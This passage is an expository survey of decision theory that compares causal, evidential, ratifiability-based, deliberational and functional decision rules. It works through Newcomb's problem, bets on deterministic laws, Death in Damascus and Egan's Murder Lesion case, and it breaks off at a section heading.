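- L is true and she asserts it (0.72). If she had denied L, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and her denial true. Both acts score 1.
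- L is true and she denies it (0.18). If she had asserted L, there would have been a miracle and her assertion would have been false. Both acts score 0.
- L is false (0.1). If we assume it would have been false either way, asserting scores 0 and denying scores 1.

So asserting L scores 0.72 and denying it scores 0.82. The gap is 0.1 however likely she is to assert it. Although she is 90% sure of the theory, under the rule she should still deny it.

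The trouble also arises for people who don't bet on physics. Schwarz discusses Dorr's case of Frank, who has spent his life defending L and is fairly sure he won't give $1,000 to charity. On Lewis's account, if Frank gave the money, L would be false and he would have wasted his life. The rule therefore gives him a powerful reason not to give, even if he would like to. Dorr blames Lewis's account, but Schwarz replies that Dorr's own account has a similar problem if Frank has spent his life defending a very detailed hypothesis about the past.

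Counting only the effects of Frank's act would help with the donation, because giving money wouldn't cause L to be false. But suppose Tim will believe whatever Frank tells him about L, and Frank wants Tim's belief to be true. If Frank denied L, then on Lewis's account L would be false, and Tim would believe that it was. Tim's true belief would be an effect of what Frank said, so on this proposal Frank should deny the theory he has spent his life defending.

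### Elga's proof

Perhaps some better way of supposing an act would avoid all this. Adam Elga argued in 2022 that none can. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out his proof. The agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and she is very confident of a deterministic theory D. Let H be the proposition that the past was in one of the states which, according to D, lead to her raising her hand. She faces each of these problems separately:

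| Bet on the laws | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | k | 0 |
| Keep down | 0 | k |

| Newcomb problem | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | m | 0 |
| Keep down | m + t | t |

It seems she should raise her hand in the bet on the laws. In the Newcomb problem she has no influence over H, so a causal decision theorist will say she should keep her hand down and collect the extra t, however small t is compared with m. P_up and P_down are her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and that she keeps it down, respectively. Elga assumes that both assign zero probability to her doing what D and the past together rule out.

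1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So P_up(H) is at least P_up(D).
2. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. So P_down(H) is at most P_down(not-D).
3. Raising her hand is better in the bet on the laws only if P_up(D) is greater than P_down(not-D).
4. So P_up(H) is greater than P_down(H).
5. In the Newcomb problem, raising scores m × P_up(H) and keeping it down scores m × P_down(H) + t. If t is small enough, raising is better.

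For example, if D has a probability of 0.99 on both suppositions, H has a probability of at least 0.99 on the supposition that she raises her hand and at most 0.01 on the supposition that she keeps it down. Raising it then has the higher expected value in the Newcomb problem whenever t is below 0.98m. She keeps her hand down for a small t only if D is improbable on at least one of the suppositions, and then she loses the bet on the laws.

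### Denying that these are decisions

Joyce replies to Ahmed that an agent isn't really making a choice if the laws and the past leave her only one option. She should therefore ignore the states that determine her act and compare the acts in the remaining ones. Joyce thinks some decisions are still possible under determinism. Someone choosing whether to take an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, which leave both acts open. In Ahmed's cases she can't use such states, because her payoff depends on the deterministic facts themselves.

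Kment objects with another bet:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

The agent is almost certain that determinism is true. If she ignores the left-hand column, she should bet against determinism to win a dollar. That can't be right, but it is hard to see how to restore the left-hand column without also restoring the states that Joyce wants her to ignore in Ahmed's cases.

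In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) ask why an agent's choice should no longer count as a decision when she cares whether a deterministic hypothesis is true. If she can deliberate about whether to take her umbrella while believing that the laws have already settled what she will do, she can deliberate about a bet in the same way.

### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

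Sandgren and Williamson propose their own rule. In their example, Simone is certain of determinism and 99% confident of a proposition about the past. Betting on the proposition will win her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and lose her $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the past it describes and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. The usual rule gives betting a score of 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.9. Yet she could win only by breaking the laws, so the bet can only lose her $10.

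They say that "if I bet, I would win a car" may be true but is irrelevant to her decision. For each act, she should delete the states in which doing it would break the actual laws, scale up her credences in the remaining states proportionally so that they sum to 1, and then calculate the causal score as usual. Under this rule, betting scores −10 and declining scores 0. In Ahmed's bet on the past, Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the rule deletes no states, so she still takes both boxes.

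Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she may ignore it. If she must be certain, a drop in her confidence from 1 to 0.99 can switch the advice from Bet 2 back to Bet 1. A lower threshold looks arbitrary, and requiring her to *know* that the outcome would break the laws brings disputes about knowledge into decision theory.

Kment has a case in which the rule fails even though the agent is certain of determinism. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time was tossed yesterday out of her sight. Here P is the proposition that the past and the laws determine that she keeps her arm down. Raising her arm is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet pays $1. If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only on heads, with a probability of 0.4. If she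 keeps it down, P is true and she wins on tails, with a probability of 0.6, so she should keep it down. But under the rule as Kment formulates it, she deletes nothing, because the laws allow each act to win or lose. Raising her arm then scores 0.4 + 0.6p, where p is her credence in P, and keeping it down scores only 0.6p.

The rule also fails in Ahmed's bet on the laws. Sandgren and Williamson later acknowledged this and suggested two repairs. One is to deny that the bet is a genuine decision, which is awkward for them because they had already argued against Joyce.

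### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow wants to keep both natural judgments: if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Together, these seem to imply that she would have done something impossible. Gallow blocks this inference by denying that "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" always imply "if A, then B and C".

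Gallow evaluates each conditional by intervening in a causal model. One model has variables for the agent's choice and for whether a miracle occurs. Neither influences the other, so changing her choice leaves the laws unbroken. Another model has variables for her choice and the initial conditions, and changing her choice leaves the initial conditions unchanged. No model may contain all three variables, because Gallow requires every combination of values to be possible, and only one choice is possible given the actual initial conditions and no miracle. This approach gives the intuitive answer to a bet on the laws and to a bet on the past. It also undermines Elga's proof, which needs a probability for every combination of laws and past.

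In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz raises eleven objections to Gallow's theory, one of which is about combining bets. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that wins $1 if no law is ever broken and loses $1 otherwise, and a second bet on the same terms that the initial conditions were C. She is confident of both, and Gallow's theory favors accepting each. But if she is offered a single bet that pays the total, her payoff depends on the laws and the initial conditions together, and Gallow has no model for that. It would be very odd if she had to accept the two bets separately but had no guidance about the package.

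Another objection is that Gallow's theory still makes the past depend on the present. Suppose an agent can bet that some historical event never happened. The actual laws and initial conditions led to the event and to her not betting. Slightly different laws, with the same initial conditions, would have prevented the event and led her to bet. A model can then use a vaguer variable, "the laws are of one of these two kinds", which leaves open whether she bets. If that variable and the initial conditions are held fixed while her choice is changed, the model implies that if she had bet, the event would never have happened.

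In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow accepts that some variables may be unsuitable for a causal model. A restriction on variables might exclude the vaguer one, but Schwarz suspects it would also exclude "a miracle occurs", which Gallow needs. The objection about combining bets seems harder to avoid, because Gallow's solution depends on never considering the laws and the initial conditions together.

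### Changing one's mind before acting

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same credences in both problems. Fusco points out that the agent can start with the same credences in both and end with different ones. This is because the prizes affect what she is inclined to do, and her inclinations are evidence about what the predictor or the laws have determined.

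Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would go. If the agent is 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw it, staying scores 7.5 and going scores 3.75. But if the agent becomes confident enough that she will go, going scores higher. Fusco permits either act, because whichever one the agent becomes sure of will then look better than the other. Fusco says the agent can likewise move towards raising her hand in the bet on the laws and towards keeping it down in the Newcomb problem.

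If a causal decision theorist faces both of Elga's problems at once, their payoffs add up. Raising her hand wins k if D is true, and keeping it down earns t for certain. If k is larger than t, neither act dominates, so she is not committed to keeping her hand down. With k = $2,000 and t = $1,000, she can raise her hand and end up confident that she made the better choice, but with k = $100 and t still $1,000, she keeps it down.

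This is a good account of the combined problem, but it doesn't seem to rescue the bet on the laws. Elga's proof applies to any single set of credences, including those the agent has at the end of deliberation. Fusco says that keeping her hand down is better in the Newcomb problem whatever the probabilities of her acts. If so, it is better given the credences she ends with in the bet on the laws, and the proof then implies that raising her hand cannot be better in that bet. Similarly, in Ahmed's version, denying L stays ahead by 0.1 however confident the agent becomes that she will assert L. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, because she thinks her advice doesn't depend on it. Her advice about a bet on the laws does depend on it, though her advice about the trip to Secaucus doesn't.

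### Giving up two boxes in a deterministic world

Kment accepts what Elga's proof seems to require and gives up the causal verdict in some Newcomb problems. His starting point is that if an agent is certain of a fact and certain that her decision doesn't affect it, she should remain certain of it when she supposes an act. Call an act *open* if it is compatible with all such unaffected facts, including the laws. Kment scores each act on the assumption that it is open. If Det says that the unaffected facts determine what she does, his rule comes to

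score(A) = P(Det|A is open) × V(A|Det) + P(not-Det|A is open) × U(A|not-Det)

where V and U are the evidential and counterfactual scores. An agent who is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act should follow the evidential rule, and one who is certain that they don't should follow the causal rule. In Ahmed's bet on the past, Bet 1 scores −1 and Bet 2 scores 1.

The rule doesn't always agree with Ahmed about the laws. Suppose the agent's credences are

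- 0.6 that L is true and determines that she will deny it;
- 0.1 that L is true and determines that she will assert it;
- 0.3 that L is false and nothing determines what she will say.

She can assert L only in the last two cases, so asserting it scores 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. She can deny L only in the first and last cases, so denying it scores 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Kment's rule therefore favors denying L, but she is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because she can't assert L in the case that makes it so probable. Many people will consider it a serious drawback of the rule.

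In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 99% reliable and the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that nothing outside her influence determines her choice, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000. If she is certain that something outside her influence does determine it, taking one box scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. Kment considers the objection that this change is too abrupt. The scores stay at 500,000 and 501,000 as the chance of the act she is going to do rises from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, and they jump only when she becomes certain that the facts determine it. He replies that the change is less surprising than it looks, because an act with any chance at all is open, whereas under determinism the act she doesn't do is not open.

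An agent who is unsure about determinism has to combine the two pairs of scores. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to take one box as both, whether or not determinism is true. If her credence in Det is q, her credence in Det given that an act is open is 0.5q/(1 − 0.5q). Taking one box scores higher if q is above about 0.002, so Kment's rule recommends two boxes in this case only if she is at least about 99.8% sure that the laws and the past leave her choice undetermined.

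## Acts that are evidence about their own effects

As an agent becomes more confident that she will take both of Newcomb's boxes, she should expect less money from either choice, but always $1,000 more from taking both than from taking one. In some other problems, leaning towards an act changes her view of what it would bring about enough that a different act may score higher. Gibbard and Harper described such a case in the paper that introduced their rule, and Andy Egan later used similar cases to argue that causal decision theory is false.

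### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's case comes from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Weeks ago Death wrote the name of a city in his appointment book, on the basis of a very reliable prediction, and the man will die if and only if he is in that city tomorrow. Staying alive is worth 10 to him, and the trip to Aleppo costs 1. If p is his credence that Death will be waiting in Aleppo, the causal scores are

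- going to Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p
- staying in Damascus: 10p

The scores are equal, at 4.5, when p is 0.45. Below that he does better to go, and above it he does better to stay. He can't change what is in the book, but his choice is evidence about it. If he is 90% confident that the book is right whichever city he chooses, then p is 0.9 once he has settled on Aleppo and 0.1 once he has settled on Damascus:

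| | After settling on Aleppo | After settling on Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Aleppo | 0 | 8 |
| Score for Damascus | 9 | 1 |

Whichever city he settles on, the other then looks much better. The evidential rule avoids this because it scores each act using credences conditional on that act. Aleppo scores 0 and Damascus scores 1, so he stays in Damascus.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden (2016) call decisions like this self-frustrating, in contrast to self-reinforcing decisions, where settling on an act makes it look better. Gallow gives a self-reinforcing case in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. A fairy godmother has left a cake, worth 10, in whichever city she predicted the traveler would visit. She tends to guess Damascus, so the cake is there with probability 0.9 if he goes to Damascus, but it is in Aleppo with probability only 0.6 if he goes to Aleppo. If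 a is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo scores 1 + 5a and Damascus scores 9 − 5a, so he should go to Aleppo if he starts out more than 80% sure that he will, and otherwise to Damascus.

It is strange that this should depend on how confident the traveler was at first that he would go to Aleppo. His initial confidence might be a clue to the godmother's prediction, but it need not be. If he follows the evidential rule, he will always end up in Damascus, however confident he was. If he began at 85%, the causal rule counts going to Damascus as a mistake before he chooses it and as the only rational choice afterwards.

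### Murder Lesion

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She has trained well and thinks she would very probably hit him if she shot. But she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and that most people who shoot have it.

Suppose a hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. The lesion guarantees a miss, and without it she is sure to hit. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.1, but it is 0.8 given that she shoots. The causal score of shooting is

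0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6

and the evidential score is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−30) = −22

So she should shoot under the causal rule and refrain under the evidential one. Her credence in the lesion can be as low as 0.1 only because she thinks she probably won't shoot. For example, if her credence in the lesion given that she refrains is 0.05, her credence that she will shoot must be about 0.07.

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Mary to shoot. He holds that an agent with two options shouldn't choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He admits that some people don't share his intuition about Mary, but says that nearly everyone shares it about another case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than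 die. If he currently thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, pressing has the higher causal score.

He also imagines someone with a time machine who wants to save a document lost in the fire at the library of Alexandria. She could smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. With capable helpers and plenty of time to prepare, she may be confident that if she tried to prevent the fire, she would succeed. But she knows the fire happened, so any attempt she actually makes will fail.

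### The middle position collapses

The trouble in Mary's case seems to be that she relies on her present credence of 0.9 that she would hit, although she knows that shooting would be evidence for lowering it to 0.2. Egan accepts that taking both boxes is right in Newcomb's problem, so he can't simply recommend the evidential rule. Egan also admits that he has no replacement for causal decision theory. Fusco nevertheless finds a rule in his argument, which weights each state by the agent's credence in the counterfactual given that she does the act:

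score(A) = Σ P(A □→ S|A)u(A & S)

Fusco points out that this rule is equivalent to the evidential rule. As Gibbard and Harper's theorem showed, in any world where the agent does A, A □→ S is true exactly when S is, so P(A □→ S|A) always equals P(S|A). The rule looks like a compromise between the two theories because it uses counterfactuals, as Gibbard and Harper do, but lets the agent take account of what she would learn about them from her act.

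Gibbard and Harper derived this from their axioms, but it also follows from the weaker assumption that each world is nearer to itself than any other world is. Rejecting conditional excluded middle is therefore not enough to avoid the result.

Lewis's move from outcomes to chances doesn't help either. Let x be a possible assignment of chances, and x(S) the chance it gives to S. The weight on S is now the sum of P(A □→ the chances are x|A) × x(S) over all x. By the same reasoning, one can replace "if A were done, the chances would be x" with "the chances are x", which gives the sum of P(the chances are x|A) × x(S). This equals P(S|A) if the agent's credences follow the chances. Suppose Mary would have a 10% chance of hitting with the lesion and a 90% chance without it. Given that she shoots, her weight on a hit is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, which is also her ordinary conditional credence.

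The same conclusion follows without conditionals. If the states are dependency hypotheses, accounting for what the agent would learn from the act means replacing P(K) with P(K|A) in Lewis's formula, which turns it back into the evidential score.

The rule tells Mary not to shoot. But in Newcomb's problem it assigns 950,000 to taking one box and 51,000 to taking both, and Egan thinks one should take both. Fusco therefore doubts that Egan can state a theory in this way that gives both verdicts. A causal decision theorist can reply to Egan that credences about counterfactuals after the act are just conditional credences, which she already learned to ignore in Newcomb's problem. *Smokers and psychos* argues further that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases.

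Fusco points out that the collapse is awkward for causal decision theorists as well. People normally expect to be better informed after learning something, and Mary will learn what she has done, so it seems she should use the credences she expects to have then. Fusco favors the reply that people don't learn counterfactuals about chances in the usual way, by conditioning. She compares such counterfactuals to sentences with "might". Someone who gives a proposition a credence of zero and then learns that it might be true should raise that credence, but conditioning can never raise a credence from zero. If accepting "if I shot, I would have a 90% chance of hitting" also changes credences directly, the formula P(A □→ S|A) may not describe what Mary will believe after she acts. This would block the argument for the rule, but Mary would still need advice about whether to shoot.

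The proof rules out one formula for the middle position, not the position itself. Mary's evidence differs from the evidence in Newcomb's problem in a way that a better rule might use. Let U_A(B) be the causal score that act B would have after the agent had settled on act A. In Mary's case the scores are

| | After settling on shooting | After settling on refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Score for shooting | −22 | 8 |
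| Score for refraining | 0 | 0 |

and in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is 95% reliable, they are

| | After settling on one box | After settling on both |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one box | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Score for both boxes | 951,000 | 51,000 |

The evidential rule compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. But taking both boxes is better in every column of the Newcomb table, while the better act in Mary's table depends on the column. The proposed remedies use the columns differently.

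### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey introduced *ratifiability* in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, hoping it would let an evidential decision theorist take both boxes. He advised agents to choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. An act A is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, A scores at least as high as every alternative B. In the notation above, this means U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every B.

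Jeffrey wanted to use evidential scores, so he had to separate the decision from the act. Suppose the agent has decided to take one box. The probability that the million is there is then 0.95, and Jeffrey assumed that it stays the same whether she carries out her decision or takes both boxes instead. Taking both is therefore worth 951,000 and taking one is worth 950,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, taking both is again worth 1,000 more, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

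This depends on the decision screening off the act. Suppose instead that the predictor can foresee last-minute changes of mind, so that the million has a probability of only 0.05 if she decides on one box and then takes both. Once she has decided on one box, taking both is worth only 51,000, so one-boxing becomes ratifiable. Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratifiability doesn't always bring the evidential rule into line with the causal one. Skyrms (1990) complains that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely. He thinks that, given a precise definition, a person who pursues a ratifiable act can't end up with an act that isn't worth choosing. He is much more doubtful that the two rules must agree at the moment of action.

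Paul Weirich and William Harper instead defined ratifiability with causal scores, supposing that the agent does the act, not just that she decides to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters with the example of a driver approaching a flooded stretch of road. Driving through may be the best act, since it is the quickest way home, but the decision to drive through may be bad, because she will swamp the car if the water is too deep.

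On Weirich and Harper's definition of ratifiability, an agent can take both of Newcomb's boxes without relying on any assumption about changes of mind. In other problems, ratifiability does not single out an act. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable act, and neither does Mary, since shooting scores 8 once she has settled on refraining. In the cake case, both cities are ratifiable, although one offers a much better chance of cake.

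Harper suggested that randomizing can help when there is no ratifiable act. Suppose the trip to Aleppo is free and the man can toss a fair coin that Death can't predict. Given that he tosses it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going, staying and tossing all score 5, and tossing is ratifiable. The same idea appears in game theory when two people who are good at predicting each other play Matching Pennies, in which one wins if their coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. Neither can settle on a side without expecting the other to exploit it, but each can ratify a decision to flip the coin. However, Weirich imagines a case in which Death will know if the man tries to randomize and will come to find him wherever he is.

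Ratifiability can also recommend the wrong act. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent may take a red, a green or a transparent box, and a predictor has filled the boxes as follows:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

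Suppose she is certain that the prediction is right. If she settles on red, green looks better by £10, and if she settles on green, transparent looks better by £30. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, because if she settles on it, all three boxes look equally good. But she would get £120 by taking the red box, and it seems perverse to take £100 instead just because she could then be sure that no other box held more.

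### Deliberating until the scores balance

An agent with no ratifiable act may still reach a stable state of mind. In Skyrms's models of deliberation, an agent raises her credence that she will do an act when that act scores better than what she currently expects from the whole problem. Skyrms says such an agent seeks the good.

If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is a, his credence p that Death is there is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. If a is 0.3, Aleppo scores 5.6 and Damascus 3.4, so he becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo. If a is 0.5, Aleppo scores 4 and Damascus 5, so he becomes less inclined to go there. The process stops when a is about 0.44, where p is 0.45 and both cities score 4.5. He may swing back and forth around this point if he changes his credences in large steps, but he will settle there if the steps get smaller.

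Mary can do the same. Shooting scores 10 − 40L, where L is her credence that she has the lesion. She stops when L is 0.25, because shooting and refraining then both score 0. At that point she is about 27% confident that she will shoot. Schwarz similarly thinks that causal decision theory doesn't really recommend that Paul press the button, and that Paul should become undecided about what to do and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

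Causal decision theorists disagree about what follows from this balance:

- Frank Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational agent is always in the balanced state, and that the process of deliberation just helps us to find it. To act in that state is to perform a mixed act, in which the probability of each option is the agent's credence that she will take it. He counts it against an act if she can foresee regretting it.
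- Joyce thinks that an agent must take account of any relevant information that she can get for free, which includes what she learns from her own inclinations. This leads her to the balanced state, where she may choose either option. She may then have grounds for regret, but Joyce doesn't think this makes her choice irrational.
- Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks that she needn't reach the balanced state at all. At every moment, she should rate her options by her credences at that moment.

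Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

Armendt's reply to Egan is the simplest. At first Mary thinks she has no lesion, and given that belief, shooting is right. Once she finds herself inclined to shoot, she should think she probably has the lesion, and then refraining is right. Armendt thinks Egan is moved by this change of mind and then blames the theory for what it recommended before the change. He also asks why she should stop there. If she becomes confident that she will refrain, she should think she probably has no lesion, and shooting looks good again. Egan's intuition comes from following only the first step of her deliberation.

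This explains well why the intuition is less reliable than it feels. It also allows for the fact that people often have to act before they have finished thinking. But Gallow thinks something is wrong with advice that changes so predictably. The man in Damascus knew all along that setting out for Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so a good theory should have taken this into account before recommending the trip. Armendt would say that the advice was meant only for the credences the man had at the time.

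Armendt suggests that someone who doesn't want to calculate the balance can just pick one of the options, since in simple problems they are equally good at the balance. The three colored boxes show the limits of this shortcut. If the agent first thinks the three predictions equally likely, she ends up with credence 2/3 that she will take red and 1/3 that she will take green, since each then scores £110 against £100 for the transparent box. She may now pick either red or green. But if the predictor foresees how she will break the tie, she will get £120 from the red box and only £70 from the green one.

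Arif Ahmed's objection of 2014, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes up as a counterexample to Joyce's treatment, brings out a related problem. Suppose someone offers to sell the man in Damascus a coin whose fall Death can't predict, for a price of 1. If he lets the coin choose the city, it scores

½(9 − 10p) + ½(10p) − 1 = 3.5

whatever p is. But for every value of p, at least one of the cities scores 4.5 or more, so a causal decision theorist will never buy the coin. He will instead pick a city himself, and Death will be there nine times out of ten. The coin would have given him an even chance of living. A committed two-boxer can answer that Death's book already names a city, and that the coin only takes away the man's chance to choose the other one. That is consistent with what the two-boxer thinks about the million, but it is much harder to believe here. The man has no idea which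 city to choose, and he knows that any method he uses without the coin will probably lead him to Death.

### Scoring an act by its advantage

Some philosophers have kept the idea that an act's evidence about its own effects matters, while ignoring its evidence about everything else. Gallow turns this idea into a rule. In a choice between two acts, he asks how much better each would be than the other, given that the agent does it:

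- the advantage of A: U_A(A) − U_A(B)
- the advantage of B: U_B(B) − U_B(A)

The agent should prefer the act with the greater advantage. David Barnett independently proposed the same rule for two acts. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes has an advantage of 1,000 and taking one has −1,000. In Mary's case, shooting has an advantage of −22 and refraining has −8. The rule therefore favors taking both boxes and not shooting, the combination that Egan wanted. It can favor taking both boxes because the million adds the same amount to both scores in a column and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

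It also gives an answer when no act is ratifiable, or when every act is. In Death in Damascus, going has an advantage of 0 − 9 = −9 and staying has one of 1 − 8 = −7, so the man should stay. In the cake case, Damascus has an advantage of 8 and Aleppo has one of 2, however confident the traveler was at the start.

Ralph Wedgwood's rule subtracts a *benchmark* for each state from the utility of the act's outcome in that state, then weights the difference by the conditional probability of the state, P(K|A). If the benchmark is the average utility of the available acts in that state, the rule agrees with Gallow's whenever there are only two acts. For example, when the million is in the box, the two acts yield 1,001,000 and 1,000,000, so the benchmark is 1,000,500. Taking both boxes is 500 above the benchmark and taking one is 500 below it, and the same is true when the box is empty.

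Using the average as the benchmark causes a problem when there are more than two acts. Suppose the man can take either of two equally good roads to Aleppo, and Death's book is equally reliable whichever he takes. If the two roads count as separate acts, Aleppo counts twice in the average. The benchmark is now about 2.7 if Death is in Aleppo and 6 if Death is in Damascus. Taking either road scores −3 and staying scores about −4.7, so he should go. With a single road, going scored −4.5 and staying scored −3.5, so he should have stayed. Surely a second road that makes no difference to anything he cares about can't be a reason to leave town. Wedgwood could avoid this by choosing a different benchmark, but he would then need to explain why that benchmark is the right one.

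Gallow avoids it by comparing acts in pairs. Each road loses to staying by the same margin as before. But pairwise comparisons can go around in a circle. In Gallow's example, an agent must choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R. If a predictor foresaw P, there is $50 in R; if he foresaw R, there is $100 in Q; and if he foresaw Q, there is $150 in P. The other boxes are empty. The predictor is 80% reliable, and his errors are equally likely to go either way. The differences in advantage are

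- 115 in favor of P over Q
- 80 in favor of Q over R
- 15 in favor of R over P

Barnett accepts that the agent's preferences go in a circle here. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational and perhaps impossible. His solution, adapted from a vote-counting system, starts with the strongest preference and works down the list, discarding any that would complete a circle. The agent keeps the first two preferences and drops the third, so she takes P.

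This rule handles the problems that were awkward for the other remedies. The agent with the three colored boxes should take the red one, since it beats green by 10 and transparent by 20. The man in Damascus should buy Ahmed's coin if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city given that he uses it. Buying it has an advantage of −1.5 over staying, while staying has an advantage of 1 − 3.5 = −2.5 over buying it, and going to Aleppo compares even worse.

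Gallow's rule has drawbacks, some of which he mentions himself. It can favor an act that isn't ratifiable over one that is, as it does with the red box. In some unusual cases with more than two acts, it even favors a dominated act. He defends this by arguing that such acts seem rational in particular decisions.

Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that the rule sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to do, even though, given that she will do it, it has better prospects than any alternative. Suppose a perfect predictor has put £100 in the left-hand box and £99 in the right-hand one if he foresaw that the agent would take the left one. If he foresaw that she would take the right one, he left the left-hand box empty and put £10 in the right-hand one. Taking the left-hand box has an advantage of 1 and taking the right-hand box has an advantage of 10, so under the rule she should take the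 right-hand box and get £10. Yet if she takes the left-hand box, she will get £100 and could not have done better. An evidential decision theorist would take the left-hand box because it pays more, and a causal decision theorist who was already inclined to take it would have no reason to change her mind. Gallow can say that the £99 she would have had anyway was a gift from the predictor rather than her own achievement, but it is hard to see why that should lead her to take the £10.

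*Egan and Agents* tries to reach Egan's two verdicts starting from evidential decision theory. It proposes a test for whether an agent's conditional credences would mislead her, as they do in Newcomb's problem. If they would, she should replace them with fictional credences that are the same for every act. The million then has the same weight in both acts' scores, so taking both boxes scores higher. If Mary's real conditional credences pass the test, she can keep them and refrain. The proposal therefore depends on whether there is a good reason for the test to treat the two cases differently.

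Two results from 2024 suggest that every remedy has a drawback. Gallow argued that any theory that removes the instability must reject the *sure-thing principle*, a relative of dominance. Roughly, the principle is that an agent should prefer A to B if she would prefer A both on learning that S is true and on learning that S is false. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Two-boxers usually defend their choice by saying that the agent would take both boxes whatever she learned about their contents. This is an instance of the sure-thing principle, which Gallow thinks they would have to give up to remove the instability.

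## Varying the decision procedure instead of the act

Jeffrey, Egan and Gallow disagree about how an agent should use what an act would reveal, but they all have her suppose that she does the act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead have her suppose that her decision procedure outputs the act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, they treat this procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. They think a rational agent asks which output of this function would have the best results. If a predictor has an accurate model of her procedure, she should suppose that if the procedure's output were different, the model's output would be too, and so would whatever the predictor did because of it.

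### Dependence on a procedure

A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but they agree because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both calculators "subjunctively depend" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case, such as when a scribe writes down what a calculator shows and her note depends on its output. Coincidences don't count, so two calculators that both happen to be pink don't subjunctively depend on each other's color. Buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. If a predictor's model is slightly faulty, the dependence is weaker but still there, as with a calculator that sometimes malfunctions.

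Let D be the output of the agent's procedure for her present beliefs and observations, and let E be an average over outcomes. The rules are then

- evidential score: E(u|A)
- causal score: E(u|do(A))
- procedure score: E(u|do(D = A))

The procedure score uses the same kind of intervention as the causal score, but it sets D instead of the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, the prediction changes with D, so taking one box scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. In the smoking case, the gene contains no model of how the smoker decides, so changing D doesn't affect her risk of cancer, and the procedure rule favors smoking. Neither the evidential rule nor the causal rule favors both taking one box and smoking. For the man in Damascus, the procedure rule favors staying there, because Death's appointment book changes with D.

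A causal decision theorist conditions on what she observes and then scores her acts. A functional decision theorist keeps the probabilities she had before the observation and scores what her procedure could return given it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing it there. If she sees the million, taking both boxes would give her $1,001,000 and taking one would give her $1,000,000, so she should take both under the evidential and causal rules. But if her procedure returned "both" in this situation, the predictor would probably have left the box empty. If she would take both boxes on finding it empty, returning "one box" on seeing the million scores 990,010 and returning "both" scores 11,000. Under the functional rule, she should therefore take one box even though she can see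 the million.

### A partner who thinks alike

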